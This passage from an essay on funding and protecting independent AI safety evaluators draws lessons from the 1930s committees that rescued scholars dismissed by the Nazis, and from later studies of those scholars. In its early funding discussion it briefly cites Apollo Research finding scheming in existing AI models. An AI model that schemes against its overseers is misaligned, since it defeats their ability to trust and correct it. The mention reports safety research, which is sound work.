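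Suppose that governments and foundations spend $60 million a year on present harms and technology donors spend $40 million on catastrophic risks. The government then cuts $30 million from the work on present harms. The share of money going to catastrophic risks rises from 40% to 57%, even though no donor has changed how much it gives. Researchers on present harms would be wrong to blame the technology donors for the ground their field had lost, because the government's cut caused the loss.

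People who fund or do research on catastrophic risk can answer the coalition with three arguments. The first is that the worry is no longer fringe. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The second is that much of the work tests existing models, as Apollo Research did when it found scheming. The third is that some harms can't be undone. A state can reverse a biased benefits decision and compensate the claimant, however late, but nobody could reverse or make up for a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity. If so, even a small chance of such a catastrophe would justify a lot of research.

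The survey Sandle reported only weakly supports this reply. A researcher might want to slow AI down because of job losses, and even one who fears catastrophe might think the next million dollars would do more good elsewhere. Apollo's result is better evidence that the subject isn't imaginary, though it doesn't show how often models would scheme in ordinary use. The argument about irreversible harm is the strongest, but it depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether the research would make it less likely. People who accept the argument disagree widely about both.

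The coalition also reasonably answers that research on present harms helps people who can already be identified, and that its results are easier to check because a biased system leaves records and victims. The two camps also share some needs. A law that forced developers to open their records would help researchers who study profiling as much as those who study scheming. The camps compete most directly over salaries.

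A complete list of grants for independent AI research since, say, 2020 would settle much of the factual dispute. It would give each grant's donor, amount, year and purpose. Two people would sort the grants into present harms, catastrophic risks and both, without seeing the donors' names. The third category is needed because some research, such as work on manipulation, could fit either of the first two. If the same donors had cut one kind of work while increasing the other, the coalition would be right about the shift and about who caused it. If the losses came mainly from government, it would be right only about the shortage.

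Rejected applications would be even more useful, since they would show whether donors turn down good proposals on present harms, but foundations have little reason to release them. Some recipients, including Epoch AI, already publish their donors and amounts, so a partial list is feasible. Even a complete list wouldn't settle how to divide the money, which depends on the probability of catastrophe and on how much weight a funder gives to people being harmed today. Forecasters' track records could help a little with estimating that probability.

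### How Scholars at Risk counts attacks

Scholars at Risk is a network of more than 650 higher education institutions that helps threatened academics, partly by finding them temporary posts. It also publishes *Free to Think*, an annual report on attacks against scholars, students and universities. The network reported 395 attacks in 49 countries and territories between July 2024 and June 2025 (*Attacks on Higher Education Linked to Democratic Decline, Including in the US*, 2025). The next edition, *Free to Think 2026* (2026), analyses 382 attacks. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *"Direct Repression" of Academics on the Rise, Report Finds* that these took place in 59 countries and territories in the year to June 2026.

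Another summary of the 2025 report, from the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), gives a total of 328 for the same countries and months. The totals differ because CAUT counted incidents, while Scholars at Risk counted attacks for its headline figure. One incident can include several attacks, as when police beat a student at a protest and then jail her. The two totals for 2025 give 1.20 attacks per incident, close to the 1.22 in Scholars at Risk's *Free to Think* (2021), which listed 332 attacks from 272 incidents.

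The 2021 edition also explains how an incident gets into the count. Staff and volunteers, including students, look for reports of six types of conduct:

- killings, violence and disappearances
- wrongful imprisonment
- wrongful prosecution
- loss of position
- travel restrictions
- other serious incidents, such as the closing of a campus

They collect news stories and, where possible, interviews with victims or witnesses and documents from courts, governments or universities. The organisation's staff then decide whether reliable sources confirm each report and whether it is serious enough to include. For the 2021 edition, they evaluated 453 reported attacks and kept 332. T-invariant's *Academic Freedom is Eroding Even in Democracies* (2025) describes the current standard as at least two independent sources.

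These checks make it fairly likely that each listed attack happened, but they don't make the total a measure of repression. Every attack counts the same, regardless of severity. In the 2021 table, the gunmen's attack on Kabul University that killed 22 people counts as one attack, and Collin College in Texas has two entries for a single day. The totals also depend on how easily Scholars at Risk can confirm what happened. Its 2025 report lists 62 incidents in the United States, 14 in Ukraine, six in Russia and two in Belarus. T-invariant, a Russian-language science publication, has itself recorded more cases in Russia and Belarus, and suspects that Ukraine's higher number reflects better information. Scholars at Risk also warns that a falling count can mean that repression has succeeded.

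Times Higher Education's *‘Unprecedented’ US attacks add to ‘grave threat’ facing global HE* (2025) reported 15 to 20 incidents a year in the United States before 2023, more than 80 in 2024, and more than 40 in the first half of 2025. Most of the rise came before the second Trump administration. T-invariant gives 43 for the first half of 2025, which leaves 19 of the 62 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025 for the second half of 2024. If these figures are comparable, more than 60 of the 2024 incidents fell in the first half of that year, when American campuses had large protests over the war between Israel and Hamas. Many of them probably concerned students and police rather than research.

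The American total then fell to 40 in the 2026 edition (Bergshoeff, 2026, *Honderden aanvallen op academische vrijheid in tientallen landen, maar soms ook herstel*), about a third lower than the year before. The drop could mean that American academics had an easier year, that there were fewer protests, or that more people kept quiet. The 2026 report also criticises full or partial immigration bans on nationals of 39 countries, and a count of incidents can't measure how many researchers such bans keep away.

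### Why AI evaluators rarely appear in these counts

*Free to Think* covers members of higher education communities, which leaves out METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the government institutes. Of the recent cases of pressure on AI and technology research, only the Stanford Internet Observatory case clearly involved a university. Other monitors have similar limits. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, keeps a database of attempts to punish scholars, including failed ones, but counts only people with an official academic affiliation as scholars. It would therefore include an evaluator at a university research centre but not one doing the same tests at a non-profit.

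The six types of conduct also fit AI evaluation badly. None of them specifically covers a developer that closes an account, lets free credits lapse or stops answering an evaluator's questions. A cancelled grant would probably have to go under "other". Loss of position is the closest match to what happens to evaluators, but somebody has to show that the employer was punishing the person's work or speech. That is easier when the employer explains its decision, which few do as frankly as the University of Arkansas. In January 2026 it withdrew an offer to make Emily Suski dean of its law school, and said that elected officials' feedback about a legal brief she had signed had influenced the decision.

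Expert ratings avoid some of these problems. The Academic Freedom Index (2026) relies on scholars' judgements of conditions in each country, including the freedom to research and teach, so it can reflect fear that never produces an incident. T-invariant reports that more than 2,000 scholars contribute, and that the American score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.91 in the late 2010s to 0.68 in 2024. The index is useful to an evaluator deciding whether a university in a particular country would be a safe host. But a national score averages over every discipline, and the index doesn't rate companies, which control most of what an AI evaluator needs.

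A better count of incidents involving AI evaluators could use Scholars at Risk's rules on sources and add lost access, withdrawn credits, subpoenas and cancelled contracts. It would also need a list of working evaluators, so that readers could distinguish ten incidents among 50 organisations from ten among 500. Getting evaluators to report would be the hard part. An organisation that depends on a developer for access takes a risk by complaining publicly, and may prefer to settle the matter privately and keep testing.

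## How scholar rescue organisations worked in the 1930s

Between 1933 and 1945, committees in London, New York and Zurich, along with one large American foundation, tried to find work abroad for scholars whom the Nazis had driven from their posts. Their files cover many people they turned away, so historians can check who was refused help as well as who got it.

### The law of April 1933

The civil service law of 7 April 1933 let the government dismiss officials, including professors, even when existing law gave no grounds for it (German History in Documents and Images, *Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service*, 1933). It retired officials of "non-Aryan descent" and allowed the dismissal of those whose political past raised doubts about their loyalty to the new state. Nobody could appeal. Four days later, a regulation classed officials as "non-Aryan" if they had even one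 Jewish grandparent (Jewish Virtual Library, *Regulation Concerning the Requirement that Civil Servants Be Aryans*, 1933).

The law exempted non-Aryan officials who had been in post since August 1914, had fought at the front, or had lost a father or son in the war. Anyone dismissed with less than ten years' service got no pension. Both rules were hardest on the young. A Jewish professor appointed before the war could keep his chair for the time being, while his assistant was dismissed without a pension and had probably published too little to be known at foreign universities.

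The British rescue council knew of 1,202 displaced university teachers by spring 1934, some of them still in Germany. A printed list from 1936 had 1,639 names in 60 disciplines, according to Michael Cox, who wrote a history of the council for the London School of Economics (LSE).

### An office in seven weeks

William Beveridge, the director of the LSE, learned of the first dismissals while visiting Vienna that spring. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just left Berlin, met him there and urged him to set up a committee in England. Beveridge's 1959 account doesn't mention Szilard, but Grenville, in a British Academy article, credits both men with founding the committee. Kohn (2009) recounts in *Nazi persecution* that Szilard wanted a university for exiles, which Beveridge thought impractical. Beveridge preferred to place people in existing universities.

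The Academic Assistance Council issued its first appeal on 22 May, 45 days after the law. It could move this fast because others provided almost everything it needed. Forty-one eminent people signed the appeal, the physicist Ernest Rutherford agreed to be president, and the Royal Society lent two attic rooms. Szilard recruited Esther Simpson, who spoke fluent German, as assistant secretary. Kohn calls her the heart and soul of the organisation, and she stayed for decades after Szilard left for America.

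After 45 days, the council had not yet made a grant. Even that delay would use up three-quarters of an H-1B worker's usual grace period, so a rescue fund for evaluators would need an office, rules and some cash before the emergency began.

### The first year's money

By August 1933 the council had raised nearly £10,000, mostly from British academics, according to *Our History* by Cara (the Council for At-Risk Academics), the council's present-day successor. *Refugee Professors*, a New Zealand newspaper's summary of the annual report, available on Papers Past, gives the first year's total as £13,223. Rutherford's June 1934 article *The Wandering Scholars* lists the rates of support as £182 a year for a single scholar and £250 for a married one.

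At those rates, £13,223 would support about 73 single scholars or 53 married ones for a year. The council gave direct grants to 49 people, and by mid-1934 the money was nearly gone. Renewing all 49 grants would have cost between £8,918 and £12,250, so the council had to raise most of the £13,223 again before it could help anyone new. Rutherford warned that without more money the council would have to abandon its scholars after one year.

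The council could instead have promised two years of support at the start, but only to between 26 and 36 people. By helping more people for one year, it in effect gambled that early results would attract new donors. The gamble paid off, and Cara puts the total raised by 1939 at £100,000. An evaluator's supporters might not be so lucky, especially if the event that ended its funding also frightened other donors.

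The council's grants were only part of the help that refugees received in Britain. Of the 389 scholars with places by spring 1934, 178 were in the British Isles, and at most 28% of these 178 lived on the council's direct grants. Universities supplied libraries and laboratories, and Manchester raised a special fund for the 16 scholars it hosted. Rutherford wrote only that 389 scholars "are known to have found" somewhere to go, although the newspaper summary credits the council with finding all 389 places.

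Some of the steadiest money came from colleagues' salaries. Staff at the LSE agreed to give up between 1% and 3% of their pay for three years, providing income that did not depend on the next appeal. The levy worked partly because the German government had no power over the contributors' jobs. A levy among AI evaluators would be less secure, since the same shock could affect both donors and recipients. Developers' employees could afford to give more, but METR, for one, would refuse their donations.

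Rutherford insisted on using only money that British universities could not otherwise have had. He feared that using any other money would harm British academics and lose the council their sympathy. Some people in Britain did resent help for refugees. A fellow member of the House of Lords wrote to him that it was "an act of treachery" to spend a penny on bringing refugees in. Cox reports that the medical profession kept refugee doctors out of practice until the war.

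It is less certain how many people the £100,000 helped. Cox's figure of at least 900 scholars is safer than Cara's statement that some two thousand people "were saved in those early years". Bodleian Libraries' *Archive of the Society for the Protection of Science and Learning*, the catalogue of the council's papers, gives about 2,000 as the number registered by the outbreak of war, and registration only meant that the office had a person's details. Divided among 900 scholars, the money comes to about £111 each, much less than one year's grant, so many of them must have received small sums, or advice and introductions instead of money.

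### One application, from 1933 to 1948

Giltaij (2014) went letter by letter through the file on Fritz Schulz, a professor of Roman law in Berlin, in the council's archive. Giltaij's notes show how, and how slowly, an application moved from one stage to the next.

Registration began with a questionnaire. According to Cox, it covered age, expertise, religion, reason for dismissal, former income, languages, family and preferred country. Schulz added a list of his publications and named three referees in England. He explained that under the circumstances he could not name any in Germany, presumably because a German colleague who praised him might have suffered for it.

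The assessments were excellent. A note from September 1933 describes him as one of the leading authorities on Roman law. But he had not yet lost his job. Berlin had only told him it would transfer him to another university, and the council had more urgent cases. In December 1935 he wrote to ask about posts in South America. A year later the council's general secretary sent his papers to a London law professor and described him as in desperate need. In October 1938 the office told one of his supporters that it could not intervene in academic appointments.

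After the pogroms of November 1938, a former student warned that Schulz's life was in acute danger. The council, by then called the Society for the Protection of Science and Learning, sent his papers to Oxford colleges. By the following May he had reached the Netherlands. Balliol College had promised £100, Oxford University Press had matched it in return for a book, and his Oxford supporter asked the society for the last £50. Simpson replied that the main difficulty was Schulz's age. He was about 60, and she wanted to know what would happen to him when the grant ran out.

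Schulz needed financial support before he could get a visa. In June 1939 his supporters had promises of £400 over two years and a sworn statement of support from a brother-in-law in New York, which they thought was enough to apply to the Home Office for a permit. He left the Netherlands in a hurry at the end of August, days before Britain entered the war, and left his furniture and library behind. The society arranged monthly payments and assured an estate agent that he would be a reliable tenant.

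Schulz now had a place to work but little security. In December the society warned him that it would have to cut grants significantly. In July 1940 the British authorities interned him along with many other German refugees. The society could not extend his research grant, but Balliol kept paying during his internment, and he was free by mid-October. The society then renewed his support three months at a time, at an annual rate of £130 in the spring of 1941, until an anonymous benefactor offered to cover a whole year.

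The file records no permanent post for Schulz. He wrote his books and became a British citizen, but in June 1948, in his late sixties, he asked for temporary support again and received another three months. Other applications ended as the council intended. For example, it supported the Berlin gynaecologist Selmar Aschheim until a French research institution made him a director in 1935.

Schulz was lucky to have several small backers, because one could continue when another stopped. But the short renewals would work badly for AI evaluation. A scholar of Roman law can put a manuscript aside for three months, but if an evaluator paused that long while testing an unreleased model, the model would probably be released before testing resumed.

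### Paying through universities

In New York, the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced German Scholars began with a letter to American university presidents on 27 May 1933. Its director in practice was Stephen Duggan, who ran the Institute of International Education, an organisation for student and academic exchange. According to Malherek's *Walter Kotschnig and the German Refugee Scholar Crisis, 1933-36*, the committee proposed that universities create "honorary chairs" for two or three years, fully funded by outside donors. The committee hoped this would give American academics without secure jobs less reason to resent the newcomers.

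The committee paid the universities, which employed the scholars. The Rockefeller Foundation did the same but typically covered only half of a salary, and the host had to find the rest. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Exiled Scholars in 11 Countries Aided by Rockefeller Foundation*, the foundation had granted $532,181 for 151 scholars in eleven countries by the end of 1936. That averages about $3,500 per scholar. The foundation reported that most of the scholars had found permanent posts.

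Under this arrangement, a scholar got an employer, colleagues and a library along with the money, and the university had two or three years to decide whether to keep the person. In the United States, a job offer could also exempt a scholar from the immigration quotas, because the law set no limit on visas for foreign professors coming to teach. The weakness was that the committee could not place a scholar whom no university wanted, however much money it had.

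An evaluator with a university host would get similar advantages today, but the university could give in to pressure, as Stanford may have done with its Internet Observatory. A rescue fund could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that the grant would follow the researchers if the university stopped hosting them.

In the first two years, academic committees in many countries raised about $1 million for displaced scholars, of which $340,000, about a third, came from the Rockefeller Foundation, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported. The foundation also helped pay the salaries of people the committees had helped to place, so adding up the organisations' totals would count many scholars twice. Walter Kotschnig, who worked on placements for the League of Nations' refugee commission and negotiated between the committees, admitted in 1939, "I do not know whether I have placed a single one."

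Money and a job offer were sometimes not enough to get a scholar out of Europe. In 1940 the Rockefeller Foundation began an emergency programme for scholars in countries that Germany had overrun or threatened. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Rockefeller Foundation's Refugee Scholar Program* records the outcomes of the programme's 89 grants. Fifty-two scholars reached America, six spent part of their travel money but never got out of Europe, and the other 31 grants lapsed because the scholar could not leave or declined. The physiologist Otto Meyerhof, a Nobel laureate, had an American visa and a post at the University of Pennsylvania, but the French authorities would not let him go. A Unitarian relief group smuggled him and his wife out of France on foot across the Pyrenees.

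### Thirty posts in Istanbul

The Notgemeinschaft, or Emergency Association of German Scientists Abroad, was the refugees' own organisation. Philipp Schwartz, a pathologist from Frankfurt, started it in Zurich in the spring of 1933 with other displaced professors. Its greatest success began when a preacher in Bern sent Schwartz a postcard about Albert Malche, a Swiss education expert who was advising Turkey on how to rebuild its university in Istanbul (Forschung Frankfurt, *Philipp Schwartz Der vergessene Retter*, 2014).

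Schwartz went to Turkey in July hoping for three posts. After a seven-hour meeting with the education minister, he had thirty, according to Physics Today's *The unlikely haven for 1930s German scientists* (2018). By the end of the year, 42 German academics had started work at Istanbul, most on five-year contracts at salaries close to their old ones. The British council's one-year grants were less secure. Schwartz had found an employer that needed a whole faculty at once and had government money to pay for it.

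Turkey dismissed dozens of its own professors almost overnight to make room for refugee scholars. The refugees also needed equipment. Turkish customs confiscated 18 boxes of laboratory apparatus from the physicist Arthur von Hippel. He tried to build instruments from what he could find in bazaars, and left for Copenhagen in 1934. An AI safety evaluator with a new salary but no compute or model access would have much the same problem.

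Junior scholars also did worse than professors. Refugee History's *Jewish Academic Solidarity in Turkish Exile* follows Fritz Rudolf Kraus, an expert on ancient Mesopotamia who came to Istanbul's archaeological museums in 1937 on a ten-month contract. He got into financial trouble and eventually borrowed from a fund that Schwartz ran on monthly contributions from the refugee professors. Only Schwartz and one colleague knew the details of how the money was spent, which protected the borrowers' privacy but meant that the fund's fairness depended on two people's judgement.

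### Who the committees chose

According to the New York Public Library's *Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars records*, the Emergency Committee helped 335 of the about 6,000 displaced scholars and professionals who appealed to it over its twelve years (fewer than 6%). Its executive committee chose whom to help using curricula vitae, colleagues' recommendations, interview reports and American academics' opinions of a candidate's teaching and personality.

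Selection was strict in Britain as well. According to the University of London's *Herr Professor and other academic refugees from the Nazis*, the council limited its grants to scholars with the best chance of a job, meaning those with an international reputation who were neither too young nor too old. It advised others to look for work in industry or teaching. Kotschnig thought only about half of the roughly 1,200 dismissed scholars were worth placing, and Malherek writes that the committees' officers generally agreed with him.

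Laurel Leff, a journalism professor and historian, attacks this record in her book *Well Worth Saving*. She concludes from case files and letters of recommendation that a scholar needed to be world-class and well connected to have a real chance in America. It also helped to be middle-aged, politically moderate, male, rich and, above all, not "too Jewish". *WWII's Refugee Academics and the Myth of a Welcoming American Academy*, The Nation's review of the book, reports that the president of Dartmouth College would consider a refugee only if the man was not "obviously Jewish". It also describes two women who held junior posts because universities had denied them the qualification for tenure because they were women. The committees then counted their low rank against them.

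In an interview excerpted in History News Network's *Well Worth Saving*, Leff adds that only 944 people received professors' visas outside the quotas between 1933 and 1941. She warns that this number and the 6,000 applications show a trend and are not definitive. Some scholars came in under the ordinary quotas, and some of the 6,000 were not scholars or found help elsewhere. By the end of 1936, about half of the dismissed German scholars (835 of 1,639) had positions abroad, 432 of them apparently permanent. The annexation of Austria in 1938 and the war then brought many more people to the committees.

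Defenders of the committees rightly point to the shortage of money. At Rockefeller's average of $3,500 a scholar, helping all 6,000 applicants would have cost $21 million, more than twenty times what the world's academic committees raised in their first two years. Universities were also short of money and posts during the Depression, so even a perfectly fair committee would have rejected most applicants.

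Scarcity explains why the committees had to choose, but not how they chose, which is Leff's main complaint. More money would not have changed the mind of a college president who objected to Jews. The Rockefeller Archive Center also blames immigration quotas for the small numbers. That explanation is weak for established professors, because their visas had no numerical limit and they usually lacked a job offer. It is stronger for assistants and independent scholars, who could not easily qualify as professors.

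It is hard to say how much harm prejudice did to the French historian Marc Bloch. The foundation considered him for the Dartmouth post, called him "a scholar of first rank" and ruled him out as "more obviously Jewish". But it also invited him into its emergency programme in October 1940, and by the following April there were American visas for Bloch, his wife and four of their six children. He refused to leave without the other two. Then a new French law barred his eldest sons from leaving, and he stayed. The Gestapo shot him in 1944. Prejudice lost Bloch the opening at Dartmouth and perhaps some months, but he later had a chance to leave, though not with his whole family.

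The committees' rule was to fund scholars who were likely to get permanent posts, because a temporary grant to anyone else only delayed the problem of finding them work. The rule was reasonable, but it may have done more harm than any of their others. Universities decided who was likely to get a post, so the rule brought their prejudices about Jews, women and older scholars into the committees' decisions, even when committee members did not share them. A fund for AI evaluators that backed the most employable applicants would import employers' preferences in the same way, and might, for example, favour engineers over social scientists.

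Foundation officers knew they were not running a relief programme. Thomas Appleget, a Rockefeller vice-president, worried in 1940 about confusing "the hardboiled desire to save intellect" with "the humanitarian desire to save lives". By then the two aims conflicted, because a scholar the foundation rejected as second-rate might die. A fund for evaluators would rarely face that choice, so it could more easily defend selecting people for the value of their work. It should still keep its files on the people it rejects, as the Emergency Committee did, so that others can check its choices later.

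### Staying out of politics

In its first appeal, the British council said that its actions implied "no unfriendly feelings to the people of any country". Beveridge and the physiologist A. V. Hill, its vice-president, had wanted to criticise the German government openly, but Rutherford and other colleagues talked them out of it. According to Kohn, they feared that Germany would put the council on a list of banned organisations, which would have made it illegal for Germans to write to it. The council could hardly have helped people in Germany without their letters.

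The caution also had a less attractive side. The council's leaders worried about antisemitism in Britain, so they stressed that the issue was "not a Jewish one alone". Kohn writes that the Royal Society thought the executive committee should have no Jewish members. Most of the council's applicants were Jewish, but it kept Jews out of its leadership to avoid offending antisemites. The council avoided a German ban, but nobody can tell how many British donors a franker appeal would have lost or gained.

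Its leaders sometimes spoke out as individuals. In 1936 Beveridge and Hill publicly backed a boycott of Heidelberg University's anniversary celebrations, and every British university stayed away. This division of labour could work for AI too. Evaluators have to judge developers' safety claims, so they can't be neutral about them. But a fund that pays their salaries in an emergency could take no position on AI policy, which would give politicians and companies less reason to attack it.

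### From emergency committee to permanent society

The founders in London and New York expected a short crisis. By 1936 Rutherford had changed his mind, and he announced a permanent successor to the council, the Society for the Protection of Science and Learning. The Society had a grants allocation committee and a small secretariat, and it took over the Notgemeinschaft's staff and archives. The New York committee kept "emergency" in its name and closed in 1945. At the Rockefeller Foundation, the social sciences director, Joseph Willits, wanted to wind down the emergency programme as early as 1942, because the longer it lasted, the more it looked like relief.

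When Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the committees that were still operating already had questionnaires, referees and contacts in universities. Malherek credits this groundwork with making a new wave of placements possible. A committee that had closed after the first emergency would have had to rebuild all of it while applicants waited.

Although the society was now permanent, it still had no permanent income. Schulz received his warning about reduced grants three months into the war, when the need was growing. The British government, working through a central committee for refugees, then took over much of the society's financial support for scholars. This freed Simpson and her colleagues to find war work for the scholars and help get them out of internment, which the government had ordered.

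## What statistical studies of dismissed scholars show

The rescue committees' files mostly cover people who asked for help. Economists have also traced scholars who never wrote to a committee, and have estimated who got out of Germany, what the universities lost and what other countries gained. Fabian Waldinger of the University of Munich wrote or co-wrote most of these studies. They share some data and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

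### A law that worked like an experiment

Comparing well-connected scholars with isolated ones isn't enough to show whether having colleagues abroad helped scholars escape. The well-connected may also have been better known, and their fame could have won them job offers anyway. The ideal experiment would assign contacts at random. A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that does something similar.

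The German dismissals of 1933 come close to a natural experiment, because the government chose whom to dismiss by ancestry and politics, not by the quality of their research. Göttingen's mathematics department lost more than half of its staff while some other departments lost nobody, so economists can compare what happened to each afterwards.

The law's exemption for men who had fought at the front added another element of chance to the dismissals. It usually protected Jewish academics who qualified until the Nuremberg Laws of September 1935, but it did not cover military doctors who had worked in field hospitals. One of two similar scholars might therefore have lost his post in 1933 while the other kept his, because the army had sent them to different places during the war.

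Economists can use an accident like this as an instrumental variable, something that changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. *Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2024) tests whether scholars were more likely to emigrate if their colleagues had emigrated early. Its instrument is the number of colleagues who lost their posts in 1933 or 1934. Dismissal pushed people abroad, so each extra colleague dismissed early meant about 0.6 more colleagues who left early. But a colleague's war record did not improve a scholar's own reputation. So if scholars with many early-dismissed colleagues were more likely to leave, the likely reason is that those colleagues had emigrated first.

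### Colleagues who left first

Becker and colleagues built a census of 1,370 dismissed academics with at least one Jewish grandparent, the criterion used in the law. They started from the printed list of displaced scholars and checked it against 76 studies of dismissals at particular universities or in particular subjects. They found exact locations for 1,327 of the academics on every date they needed.

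Two of these academics counted as having a professional tie if they had worked in the same subject and city at the same time between January 1929 and January 1933, even if they weren't friends or co-authors. The average scholar had 11.2 ties to early emigrants, meaning people who had left Germany by January 1935.

Some departments might have helped their members in other ways, so the economists relied on differences in ties that came from ordinary job moves. For example, the mathematician Stefan Cohn-Vossen, who emigrated early, had moved from Göttingen to Cologne in 1930. Mathematicians who joined Göttingen before that move had one more tie to an early emigrant than those who arrived after it.

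Ten more ties to early emigrants raised a scholar's chance of emigrating by January 1939 by 5 percentage points, about as much as having worked abroad before 1933. The effect is modest, because ten more ties would nearly double the number the average scholar had, and 74% of the whole group had left by 1939. Among those still in Germany in January 1935, fewer than half got out by 1939, and the estimated effect of ten more ties is almost 14 percentage points. The economists give this larger estimate less weight because leaving early was partly a choice.

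Early dismissals might also have frightened scholars into emigrating, even without help from abroad, as they watched their departments empty. Becker and colleagues reply that newspapers reported the dismissals constantly, so every Jewish academic knew about the danger. This isn't quite convincing, since seeing colleagues lose their jobs may be more frightening than reading about dismissals elsewhere.

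Their evidence on destinations is a better answer, because fear could explain why people left but not why they followed their colleagues. Ten more ties to early emigrants in the United States or Britain raised a scholar's chance of going to one of those countries by 43 percentage points and lowered the chance of going anywhere else by 30. These estimates are less secure than the main one, because the instrument predicts who left but not where they went. Former colleagues also had a 5% chance of working in the same foreign city and subject at some point between 1934 and 1945, compared with 0.3% for other pairs in the same subject.

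The mathematician Richard Courant was one of these early emigrants. He left Göttingen in 1933, spent a year at Cambridge and then moved to New York University. He found Fritz John a temporary place at Cambridge, helped him get a permanent post in Kentucky and later brought him to New York. In a 2021 version of their paper, Becker and colleagues add that the British and American committees took Courant's advice on which mathematicians needed money. Felix Hausdorff, one of the founders of topology, asked him for a research fellowship, but Courant could not find one. Hausdorff killed himself in 1942 when he faced deportation.

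Ten more ties to former colleagues raised a dismissed scholar's chance of emigrating by about 15 percentage points in the humanities and social sciences, but by only 3.5 points in the natural sciences and medicine. A former colleague could tell a foreign university things that a CV didn't. This mattered less in the sciences and medicine, where foreign universities already read German journals and could judge the work themselves.

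Recent colleagues mattered about twice as much as earlier ones. Ten more ties to people who were still colleagues in January 1933 raised the probability of emigrating by 9.7 percentage points, compared with 5 points for ties that had ended by then. If there were no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. Recent colleagues may have known more about a scholar's unfinished work, or emigrants may have been able to help only a few people and chosen those they had seen lately.

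### The 94% who escaped and the committee's 6%

The economists found that 94% of these academics escaped the Holocaust. The Emergency Committee in New York helped fewer than 6% of the people who appealed to it, but that figure covers a different group and measures how many received the Committee's help, not how many escaped.

The 94% are all the scholars whom the Nazis did not murder, drive to suicide or deport to a camp. By January 1945, 81% had emigrated and 310 of the 1,327 had died, mostly from causes such as heart attacks and cancer. Scholars who died of such causes count towards the 94% even if they never left Germany. Those who emigrated didn't necessarily find academic work. The economists recorded where people were, unlike the committee, which counted the people it had helped.

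The committee's applicants also came from a wider group, including professionals and people from Austria and the invaded countries, while the census covers only academics whom German institutions had dismissed. By January 1935, 52% of those academics had already left.

Scholars also emigrated without the committee's help. By January 1945, 473 people in the census had reached the United States and 246 had reached Britain. The committee helped 335 people in all, so at least 138 of those who reached the United States did so without it. According to *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010), many mathematicians found posts without any aid organisation because German mathematics was so highly regarded. Older and less renowned scholars had more trouble.

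The high rate of escape therefore doesn't show that the committee's rejections were harmless. To find out how much harm they did, someone would have to match the committee's files to the census person by person. Academics also had advantages that most people lacked. Only 51% of Germany's Jewish population as a whole had emigrated by 1945.

### What the universities lost

Waldinger's 2010 study is about the students the dismissed professors left behind. He traced everyone who earned a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938. About 18% of mathematics professors lost their posts in 1933 and 1934, and he used those losses as an instrumental variable for each department's quality, which he measured by how often other researchers cited its staff.

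A fall in faculty quality of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely departments differ, lowered a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of ever becoming a full professor by 10 points. It also reduced the student's lifetime citations by about six, when the average was 11.

Established scientists depended less on their department colleagues. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found that losing even very good colleagues from the same department did not reduce the output of those who stayed. However, a summary of the paper reports that professors' productivity depended strongly on the quality of their co-authors, wherever those co-authors worked.

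Departments as a whole still declined, and the decline lasted. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the effect of losing scientists with that of losing buildings to Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted, while losing 10% of its buildings and equipment lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect faded. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, attribute the lasting decline to hiring, because departments that had lost good scientists later recruited weaker ones.

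*War and Science in Ukraine* similarly suggests that the loss of people accounts for most of the fall in the country's research during the current war, though it also reports that 22% of Ukraine's top universities have suffered physical destruction.

### What American chemistry gained

Moser and colleagues (2014) asked whether the émigrés made Americans more inventive. They chose chemistry because chemists patent much of what they discover. Of the 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of those later worked in the United States.

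The economists studied 166 classes of technology in which German or Austrian academic chemists had held American patents. Émigrés to the United States had patented in 60 of these classes, and the other 106 served as a comparison. The economists left out the émigrés' own patents to measure only their effect on others. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' classes relative to the rest.

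The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow, so the economists used an instrument, the classes in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to plan for an American career. This method gives an increase of 71% in the paper's 2013 version. One explanation for the higher figure is that antisemitism kept émigrés out of the most promising American fields, so the simple comparison understated their influence. For example, the chemical company Du Pont rejected the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish.

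The increase came from people who were new to the émigrés' fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. It came slowly, and the effects were largest in the 1950s and early 1960s. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because only 13 émigrés held any of the patents that defined the 60 classes, and the estimates become smaller or less precise when the economists account for each class's earlier trend.

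### Scientists who kept their posts but lost their journals

The First World War cut scientists off from foreign research without removing them from their jobs. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used date stamps in Harvard's library to measure delays in journal deliveries. A leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 days in 1917. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926 and excluded them from many conferences.

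The share of citations going to recent enemy research, compared with research from home, fell by about 85%. Citations to the enemy's pre-war research did not fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists hadn't seen the new work. If they had been refusing to cite the enemy, they would presumably have dropped the old papers too.

The economists measured the damage by comparing fields that had relied on the best foreign research before the war with fields that had relied on domestic research. American biochemists, unlike American biologists, had depended on work from the other side. After 1914 the biochemists' output of papers in leading journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who relied on the most cited 1% of research lost at least twice as much output as those who relied on the most cited 3%. The most productive scientists had the largest losses.

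The war disrupted science in many other ways, but the result held when the economists allowed each field on each side to change differently from year to year, and when they left out chemists, who did the most weapons work.

### What evaluators could take with them

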